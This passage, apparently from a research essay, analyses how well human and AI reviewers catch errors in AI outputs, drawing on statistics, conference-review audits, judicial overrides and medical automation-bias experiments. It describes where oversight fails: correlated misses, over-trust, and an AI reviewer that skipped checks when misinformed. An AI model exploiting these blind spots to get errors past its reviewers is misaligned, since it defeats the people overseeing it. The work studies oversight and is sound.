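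The accepted estimates still have a standard deviation of about $88. If the limits are *k* standard deviations either side of the average, the variance shrinks by the factor

1 − 2*k*φ(*k*) / (2Φ(*k*) − 1)

where φ(*k*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *k* and Φ(*k*) is the share of the curve below *k*. For *k* = 2 the factor is 0.774, and its square root is 0.88. Only 4.6% of estimates fall outside the limits. They account for about a quarter of the variance, and the rest comes from estimates that look perfectly ordinary.

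| Adjuster accepts | Estimates rejected | Standard deviation of accepted estimates |
|---|---|---|
| $700 to $1,300 | 0.3% | $99 |
| $800 to $1,200 | 4.6% | $88 |
| $900 to $1,100 | 32% | $54 |
| $950 to $1,050 | 62% | $28 |

An adjuster who wants to cut the spread to about a quarter of its original size has to reject most of the model's estimates. Even this assumes the adjuster knows where the middle is and never misjudges whether an estimate falls within the limits. If the repair costs $1,200, limits centred on $1,000 make the estimates more alike without making them more accurate.

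For right-or-wrong answers, redrawing until the reviewer accepts has a similar limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that accuracy can't rise above the checker's precision, meaning the share of accepted outputs that are right. In the notation used here, that ceiling is

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

At the 90% clinic, the ceiling is 94.5%, about what the doctors achieve by rewriting. At the 98% clinic, it is 98.9%, so the hurried doctors would do much better by pressing "regenerate" than by rewriting the replies.

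That advice only works if each new draft has a fresh chance of being right. If the model always gets a message wrong, each new draft gives the doctor another chance to miss the error. A doctor who catches 50% of errors will approve a wrong draft within three tries 87.5% of the time, and will eventually approve one if they keep going. Models do fail repeatedly on particular problems. On one mathematics test, Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, solved an average problem 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer on 96% of them. Iyengar calculates from the model's record on each problem that the real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

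Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already made the basic point for code checked by automatic tests, which is that drawing more samples doesn't make the tests any less likely to pass a wrong program. The best number of attempts was often below ten, because beyond that the harm from accepted errors outweighed the benefit of extra tries. Both papers study automatic checkers, but the ceiling applies to any checker that accepts some wrong answers, including a doctor.

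### Why a second reviewer may add little

Two doctors who each miss 50% of errors will together miss 25% only if their misses are independent. Suppose half of the errors are blatant and half are subtle, and each doctor misses 10% of the blatant ones and 90% of the subtle ones. Each still misses 50% overall. But if their misses are independent within each type, together they miss 1% of the blatant errors and 81% of the subtle ones, or 41% of all errors.

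*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the general rule, which Eckhardt and Lee first derived for pairs of computer programs written by separate teams. The chance that both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of difficulty across cases. For the two doctors, that is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The variance adds 0.16 even if the doctors never talk to each other, share no training and don't copy each other's verdicts, because some errors are harder to see than others.

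Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three versions deciding by majority vote were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, although some groups were worse than some individual versions. A second opinion can therefore help even when failures are correlated, though less than if they were independent.

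The clinic can also benefit if the two checkers tend to miss different errors. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, write the chance of a joint miss as the product of the two miss rates plus their covariance, which is negative if each checker is strong where the other is weak. If a pharmacist missed 90% of the blatant errors and only 10% of the subtle ones, the doctor and the pharmacist would together miss 9%. Such an exact reversal of the doctor's miss rates is unlikely in practice, but using different methods still makes simultaneous failure less likely, as *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* concludes for programs.

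A second doctor also raises more false alarms. If either doctor's objection is enough to flag a draft, and their false alarms are independent, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.75%. At the 90% clinic, adding a second doctor would raise accuracy from 94.05% to 95.9% if the two doctors' misses were independent. If their misses overlapped as described above, accuracy would reach only 94.4%, a very small gain for twice the work.

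Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote can make results worse. Iyengar shows that this happens when voting increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. AI judges met this condition on one mathematics test, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on a science test.

### The model and the reviewer as a pair

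The same reasoning applies to the model and the doctor, because an error escapes only if the model makes it and the doctor misses it. Suppose half of the clinic's messages are easy and half are hard. The model errs on 2% of easy messages and 18% of hard ones, and the doctor misses 20% of the errors on easy messages and 80% of those on hard ones. Then 7.4% of replies go out wrong. This is higher than the 5% obtained by multiplying the model's average error rate (10%) by the doctor's average miss rate (50%), because the model makes most of its errors on hard messages, where the doctor misses more of them.

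A clinic that tested its doctors by planting errors evenly across messages would measure a catch rate of 50%, but the doctors catch 26% of the errors the model actually makes.

A better model may not help much either. Strigini and colleagues give an example in which software marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. Their numbers are illustrative but have realistic orders of magnitude. The reader misses 14% of easy cancers and 40% of difficult ones even when the software has marked them correctly, and misses more when it hasn't. Together, the reader and software miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers by 90% lowers this only to 18.7%, and doing the same for difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Perfect software would lower it to 16.6% if the reader didn't change.

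The reader might well change as the tool improves. Strigini and colleagues warn that people may become less attentive, so the formula is safest for small improvements. A better model's remaining errors may also be harder to spot. On three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that automatic checkers wrongly accepted a larger share of the errors made by more capable models.

### How long a reviewer should check

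The calculations above treat the catch rate as fixed, but it depends on how long the reviewer spends on each output. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes what happens when the number of outputs grows but reviewers have no more time to check them. Suppose the clinic's messages double from 1,000 to 2,000 a month, 10% of the drafts are wrong, and the rush cuts the catch rate from 50% to 25%. The doctors still catch 50 errors a month, so a log of caught errors shows no change, while escaped errors triple from 50 to 150.

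How much time, then, is checking worth? Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search for a single error and borrows a formula from the naval search theory of the 1940s. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

*s*(*V*) = 1 − exp(−*V*/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With κ = 5, the reviewer finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. Each extra minute finds less than the one before.

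Let *q* be the share of drafts that contain an error, *R* the minutes needed to repair an error the reviewer finds, and *c* the minutes that an escaped error costs someone later. After *V* minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error the reviewer hasn't found is *q* exp(−*V*/κ). Checking for a little longer finds it at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. Another minute of checking is therefore worth its cost only while the chance of an unfound error is above

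*q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*)

If *q* starts below *q*†, checking isn't worth the time. Otherwise, the reviewer should check for κ ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes. Lijo's example has κ = 5, a repair time of 10 minutes and a loss of 600 minutes (ten hours) for an escaped error, so *q*† is about 0.85%.

A reviewer who follows this rule always stops when the chance of an unfound error has fallen to 0.85%, whether that chance started at 30% or 1%. A better model therefore takes less time to check, but the rate of escaped errors stays the same until the model is good enough to need no checking. The table applies Lijo's formulas to a reviewer who knows the model's true error rate and to one who believes it is ten times lower.

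| True error rate | Checking time, knows the rate | Escaped errors | Checking time, trusts too much | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 6.3 min | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0.8 min | 8.5% |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 0.85% | none | 5% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | none | 1% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

Trusting the model too much saves time during review but loses more later. At a true error rate of 10%, the over-trusting reviewer finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner, but the extra errors that escape add about 46 minutes per draft later, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Trusting the model ten times too little loses less time. It adds about 11.5 minutes of checking but saves about 4.5 minutes later because fewer errors escape, a net loss of about 7 minutes. To be 95% confident that a model is good enough to go unchecked in this example, an organisation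 would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

In the model, making checking quicker reduces escaped errors, for instance by showing the source beside each claim. Halving κ halves *q*† and therefore the escaped errors. Higher stakes also lead to more checking, but only if the reviewer bears the consequences. If an escaped error takes up 600 minutes of people's time but only 60 of those are the reviewer's, a reviewer who counts only their own time won't check the output of any AI model with an error rate of 10% or less.

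Huang and colleagues study this mismatch between the worker's interests and the institution's. In their model, a worker compares the effort of checking with the personal benefit of getting the task right, and a tiny difference in checking ability can determine whether the worker checks carefully or not at all. A better AI can therefore lower the quality of some workers' output, even though none of them is lazy or biased in the model.

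Lijo's results assume that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that false alarms never spoil a correct draft. They also assume that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check and aims to minimise total time, including time later lost to escaped errors. The constant rate of escaped errors depends on these details. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error found, the rate is 0.60% for a model that errs 30% of the time and 0.84% for one that errs 2% of the time, so slightly more errors escape with the better model. The rate is also not constant with other detection curves. The finding about over-trust, however, holds for any detection curve. A reviewer who underestimates the error rate never checks longer, or lets fewer errors through, than one who estimates it correctly.

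### Lijo's test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer and says the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Each brief was either correct or had one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up the lines of the filings one at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures, at 27 minutes in total, was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

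The detection curve flattened roughly as assumed in the model. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. But when Lijo told it the true error rate, it looked up either nothing or every line in 96% of its reviews, switching between the two close to the break-even point instead of adjusting its effort gradually. Because nine lookups caught everything, no errors escaped at error rates of 10% and above, and the test couldn't show whether escapes settle at a constant level above zero.

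Over-trust had the predicted effect. On drafts with a true error rate of 30%, Lijo told the reviewing model that the rate was 3%. The model made about 7 fewer lookups per brief than when it knew the true rate, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew. By the time values in its instructions, it saved about 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of lost time later. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so the whole loss came from skipped lookups. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

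The experiment used one reviewer model, and planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Lijo hoped to test this on the natural mistakes of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, but Haiku made none in 140 briefs. On 20 of those briefs, Sonnet looked up every line and corrected nothing. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

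## How much human reviewers disagree

In the worked examples, the clinics' doctors added at least half of the variation left after review, but those examples used invented error rates. An organisation can measure how much real reviewers vary by giving the same case to several people who work separately and comparing their verdicts. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this a noise audit in their book *Noise* (2021).

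### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice tested how often its reviewers disagree. In 2014, its organisers picked about 10% of the submitted papers at random and sent each to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees made opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers. The 2021 organisers repeated the test with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers that a second committee had the same paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 of them.

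| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Opposite decisions expected if both committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Kappa is roughly a third in both years. The 2021 figure slightly overstates agreement, because 118 papers were withdrawn by their authors after they saw the first reviews, and the figure counts these as agreements. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the rest.

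Many of the splits were close calls. When the 2021 organisers showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews, 48% of the chairs' answers described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. In another 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair preferred the other committee's. But some committees had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other committee missed. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

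Agreement was worst on rare verdicts. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for possible ethical problems and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. This is a bad sign for workflows that rely on reviewers to notice and escalate unusual cases.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) describes these two experiments as the only direct measurements of their kind. It uses public scores from ICLR, a similar conference, to estimate that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates more disagreement. It models decisions based on first-round scores alone, and estimates that new reviewers would accept only 47% of the same papers for ICLR 2027, compared with 56% for 2023. Accepting papers at random would reproduce 32% of the list.

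Part of their explanation is that reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much in 2025 as in 2023, but the estimated variance between papers fell by a third, so reviewer noise had more influence on which papers were accepted. Similarly, if a better AI model makes a clinic's drafts more alike in quality, which drafts the doctors flag could depend more on who reads them.

Research papers are unusually hard to judge, and two doctors would probably agree more often about the dizzy patient. But poor agreement also occurs outside machine learning. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) cites a study from 2000 in which reviewers in clinical neuroscience agreed barely more often than chance.

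### Surgeons rating the same AI summaries

In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 15 cardiac surgeons rated the same ten AI-written summaries of patients' hospital stays. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on five qualities, with a doctor's note beside it for comparison.

The intraclass correlation measures agreement as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the summaries. It ranged from 0.62 for overall quality and completeness to 0.77 for correctness. These values describe the average rating of all 15 surgeons, but a hospital would normally have one person check each summary. For a single surgeon, the Spearman–Brown formula gives only 0.10 to 0.18. These estimates are rough because there were only ten summaries, and if the summaries were similar in quality, the values would be low even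 if the surgeons were fairly careful.

The low marks for correctness are more troubling because many seem to have been false alarms, given by surgeons who trusted a faulty doctor's note over a correct AI summary. Of the 150 correctness ratings, 35 were a 1 or a 2, and 26 of those concerned suspected errors in the count of days since surgery. Gao and colleagues checked the counts against the patients' records and found no such errors in the AI summaries, but they did find them in four of the ten doctors' notes.

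### Judges who override a fixed score

Courts offer a cleaner test because some use deterministic risk scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a mid-Atlantic US city where software scores each arrested person from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest before trial, based on factors such as age and criminal record. The software recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 and release for everyone else. When similar defendants get different outcomes, the difference therefore comes from the judge.

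The study covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. Judges overrode the software's recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The court's rota assigned cases more or less at random, but some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%, so the outcome for many defendants must have depended on which judge was on duty.

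Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge wouldn't look worse just for being lenient. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest scores. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done, so they estimated this from the judges who released nearly everyone.

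About 90% of the judges (roughly 56) did worse than the score and 10% (roughly 6) did better, although the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify who was in each group. An estimated 69% of the judges, with a standard error of 14 points, did worse than they would have by picking people to release at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%.

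The better judges and the others overrode the score about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court couldn't have found the better judges by counting overrides. The two groups differed in how they used information that the score left out. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race.

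The weaker judges were also less consistent in their own decisions. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. Detaining more of them did not detectably reduce misconduct rates.

### When disagreement reflects knowledge

Some disagreement between reviewers is reasonable. A doctor may know that the dizzy patient lives alone and has fallen before, and two sensible doctors may differ over how soon to see someone. An audit that only compares verdicts can't distinguish reasonable disagreement from noise.

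Later outcomes can help separate a reviewer's leniency from their skill, provided that cases are assigned at random. Angelova and colleagues used this method to measure judges' skill at predicting misconduct, and the successful 10% of judges are good evidence that some overrides draw on real knowledge. Bail law in the city they studied gives judges one measurable aim, which made this easier, but few reviewers of AI text have an aim that clear.

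Chouldechova (2022) studied a child-maltreatment hotline where a software glitch showed call workers the wrong risk scores for some families. The workers overrode many of the wrong scores, and they overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones, which would not have happened if they were overriding at random. This is about the best evidence there is that a reviewer can catch an error without being told there is one.

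In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied what radiologists could see. Radiologists performed better with contextual information about the patient, but AI predictions brought no improvement on average because radiologists didn't combine them well with what they knew about the patient.

Good results after an override aren't always evidence of good judgement. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found that parolees reoffended less when their officers chose stricter supervision than an algorithm had recommended. The officers may have picked the right people, but stricter supervision might reduce reoffending no matter who receives it.

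Research papers have no agreed standard of quality, so this question is harder to settle for NeurIPS. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of three parts: a part that all reviewers share, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's individual opinion of the paper. After they removed general harshness, about half of the remaining variation was individual opinion. Scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, though they did among rejected papers.

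Even so, Cortes and Lawrence don't want to remove all the variation. If errors are inevitable, varying them keeps the same kind of paper from being rejected everywhere. This is a reason for caution about AI reviewers, which made more consistent decisions than the human committees in a comparison in *APRES* (2026).

For a patient, though, legitimate discretion reduces consistency just as noise does. If one doctor has patients come in tomorrow and another has them come in next week, the clinic is hard to predict even if both doctors have good reasons.

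### The label on a recommendation

Reviewers also respond to things that should make no difference. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check the mark on a student's exercise. The proposed mark was always 5 out of 10 and always wrong. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had proposed it, and half that an AI had.

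A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed one was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposed one was too lenient. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own marks were from the fair mark.

| Proposed mark | "Colleague" label | "AI" label | Adjusted difference |
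|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 points (not significant) |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues estimate the effect at 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers and their counties. Without that adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

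They explain this by saying that teachers see a harsh AI as competent. But they also found that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

The errors that remained under either label matter more than the label itself. Teachers' final marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair mark on average, even though the proposed mark was only 3 points off and a checklist that real marking lacks made the fair mark easy to work out.

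### What averaging buys

Averaging the judgements of several reviewers reduces the noise. If reviewers' scores for the same case have a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* independent scores has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. For example, if claims adjusters' estimates for the same dented car have a standard deviation of $100, the average of four independent estimates has a standard deviation of $50, and it takes 16 adjusters to reduce it to $25.

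Applied to the surgeons, the Spearman–Brown formula shows how reliable smaller panels would have been:

| Surgeons per summary | Noise, compared with one surgeon | Intraclass correlation, overall quality | Intraclass correlation, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 58% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 26% | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Averaging doesn't remove an error that reviewers share. If an AI label pulls every teacher's mark 0.3 points in the same direction, it pulls the average of 100 teachers by 0.3 points as well. More generally, if the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of *c*, the variance of the average is

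σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) / *n*

which never falls below *c*σ². With a correlation of 0.25, the adjusters' $100 can't fall below $50 however many of them the insurer hires.

This is a reason to collect verdicts before reviewers talk to each other. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had discussed the paper. But at NeurIPS 2021, discussion did little to bring the two separate committees closer together. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it.

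Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated what happens if reviewers adjust their scores as they did in 2025 but learn nothing new about the papers. Agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions may do better because they can bring new information.

Adding reviewers also takes a lot of time. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of reviews for ICLR 2027 took 188 working years, assuming three hours per review. Raising the number of reviews per paper from about 3.1 to 3.9 would take roughly 50 more working years and, in their model, would raise the share of accepted papers that should have been accepted from 58.5% to 60.8%.

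A clinic could average its doctors' ratings of how urgent a message is, but it couldn't average the letters they write. If one doctor writes "come in this week" and another writes "wait a few days", someone still has to choose between them.

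## Experiments in which people judge AI outputs of known correctness

Researchers test reviewers on AI outputs already known to be right or wrong, because when two reviewers disagree, comparing their verdicts doesn't show which of them is right. Some researchers plant the errors themselves, and others check real outputs against an answer key. They can then count how many wrong outputs people catch and how many right ones people reject.

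*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) labels the four things that can happen when a person sees AI advice:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence |
| The person overrides it | Detrimental override | Corrective override |

Corrective overrides give the catch rate, and detrimental overrides give the false-alarm rate. Both rates are easiest to measure when only two answers are possible, because anyone who rejects a wrong answer is left with the right one. With longer answers, such as a letter checked by a doctor, the reviewer can spot a mistake and still replace it with another, so experiments usually score the final version.

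These experiments leave out much of what makes review hard. No patient suffers if a participant misses an error. Participants usually work through one short session, so the results are weak evidence of how attentive they would be after months of drafts that were nearly all fine. The error rates are also far higher than most organisations would accept. In four of the medical experiments described below, between 22% and 50% of the AI's outputs were wrong. Participants who see frequent errors might stay alert or learn to distrust the AI. The results are therefore better evidence of how reviewers make mistakes than of how often the doctors in a particular clinic will make them.

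### Following wrong suggestions

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research and treats a 2023 experiment as the clearest measurement of it in medicine. For that experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an X-ray looks. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

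| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Share of a model's variance that would survive review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 36% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 32% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 14% |

The last column shows the square of the gap between the two accuracy rates, as in the calculation for the two invented clinics. It is only a rough guide because it treats all the X-rays as equally hard. But if a model had suggested the right rating on some runs and a wrong one on others, much of that inconsistency would have ended up in the less experienced radiologists' reports.

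Sánchez cautions that these figures are not estimates of the effect's size in routine screening. The AI was simulated, its error rate was far above that of tools in clinical use, and the ratings had no consequences.

Reviewers also tend to miss what the AI misses. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI failed to mark fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. This comparison is more informative than the one with wrong suggestions because it measures the same readers without AI, though ten readers is a very small sample.

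Training in AI doesn't reliably prevent people from being misled by wrong AI outputs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course, part of it on evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. The trial had no untrained doctors, so the course may still have helped.

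*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial that tried to counter the effect. In it, 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating gave them new evidence about each case, which by the earlier calculation should help more than general suspicion. But the trial can't separate the rating's effect from that of the benchmark figures, because the same doctors saw both.

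*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) that closely resembles the dizzy patient's clinic. Twenty primary care doctors each answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI drafts, 4 of which contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor fixed all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

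Based on these counts, two of these doctors given the same faulty draft would treat the error the same way, both fixing it or both leaving it in, only a little over half of the time. Having a second doctor check separately would help, but both doctors would still miss the error at least 41% of the time.

Reviewers may be more willing to overrule an AI than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, five radiologists and a commercial AI program each gave a first opinion on X-rays from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. Four other radiologists then confirmed or changed those opinions. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would overturn it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, probably because its first opinions were less accurate (80.8%, against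 85.0% for the radiologists). At the cancer rate of a real screening programme, 20.8% of women would have been recalled for more tests when the AI read first, compared with 16.8% when a radiologist did.

This result is hard to reconcile with others. Greek teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it, and Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. The source of a suggestion probably matters less than whether the reviewer can easily check it.

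### When the system gets worse

Most of these experiments hold the AI's quality fixed. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) varies that quality, which makes it the most direct test of whether review keeps results steady while a system changes. The researchers asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. All participants read beforehand that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its verdicts so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

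| | First ten sounds | Last ten sounds |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 90% | 0% |
| Participants' accuracy after seeing the AI's verdict | 81% | 58% |
| Standard deviation of participants' scores | 11.5 points | 25.3 points |
| Standard deviation that luck alone would produce | about 12 points | about 16 points |

The accuracy of someone who copied the AI would have dropped by 90 points, and that of someone who ignored it would have barely dropped. The participants' accuracy dropped by 23 points, so about a quarter of the AI's decline reached the final answers. Review made the results steadier, but it lowered accuracy when the AI was right 90% of the time and raised it when the AI was right 60% of the time or less. In the latter case, people would have done better still with no AI. Half of the participants answered each sound before seeing the AI's verdict, and the accuracy of those first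 answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks.

A straight line between the first and last blocks suggests that checking this AI was worthwhile only while its accuracy was below about 78%. The true threshold could easily be well above or below that, because the estimate uses only two blocks.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do at least as well as the person alone. The participants failed the first standard at the start of the experiment and the second for the rest of it. A hospital would have to choose a standard before it could say whether its doctors' review was working.

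The participants' scores also varied more as the AI got worse. With only ten sounds each, some people would score higher than others by luck. In the first block the scores varied no more than luck would produce, but in the last block they varied much more. Some people were resisting the AI and others were following it, so a patient's result would have depended more on who was reviewing when the system was failing.

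Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes in the system. But participants overrode the AI more often in the last block than in the first. The last ten verdicts were all wrong, so every correct answer in that block was an override, and the override rate was 58%. In the first block, the rate must have been between 9% and 29% to give the accuracy that Schlicker and colleagues observed. A hospital that counted overrides across all its doctors could have detected the failure even though most of the doctors didn't notice it. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers, who can watch results in bulk, may be better placed than individual doctors to detect a malfunction.

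The experiment has several weaknesses. It ran from October 2023 to May 2024, when most doctors had less experience of AI than they have now. Eighteen of the 48 participants were still students and only 11 were experienced doctors, although adjusting for experience did not change the conclusions. The AI's performance also collapsed within 40 sounds and never recovered, whereas a real fault might be slight or intermittent.

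In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of sound waves that didn't match it, as an extra warning sign. The mismatch probably didn't make the sounds harder to judge, because the participants who answered first also saw it and their first answers did not become less accurate.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Schlicker and colleagues had half of the participants answer before seeing the AI's answer, to test a common remedy for automation bias that designers call cognitive forcing. Making reviewers reach their own judgement first is meant to get them to treat the AI's answer as a second opinion, because they may otherwise just look for reasons to agree with it.

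Judging first did not help here. Over the whole experiment, the two groups were about equally accurate. On the last ten sounds, those who judged first were right 52% of the time, while those who saw the AI's verdict first were right 65% of the time. The judge-first group had started with better answers. Because the AI was wrong about all ten sounds, anyone who disagreed with it was right, and anyone who changed an answer to match it gave up a correct one. With only 24 people in each group, the gap between the groups is less certain than the lack of benefit from judging first.

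A loss of confidence may explain why people gave up correct answers. In the judge-first group, confidence in the first answers fell over the four blocks even though their accuracy didn't. Trust in the AI also fell, but more slowly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale across both groups. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants began to doubt themselves before doubting a system advertised as 96% accurate.

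An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) fits this explanation. It covers 206 cases in which one of 27 participants gave an answer and then saw that an AI had given a different one. Participants switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% of the time when it was highest. Answering first therefore protects reviewers less when they are unsure of their answer.

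Other experiments on judging first have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites earlier work in which cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. It also cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing methods all failed. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced shoppers most if they saw the summary before reading any customers' reviews. If they read the reviews first, the summary often changed nothing. Unlike the participants in the heart-sound experiment, who had only their own hearing to rely on, these shoppers had evidence from the reviews.

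Judging first can also cost accuracy if the AI is good. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed cases and chose the next steps:

| Who did the work | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
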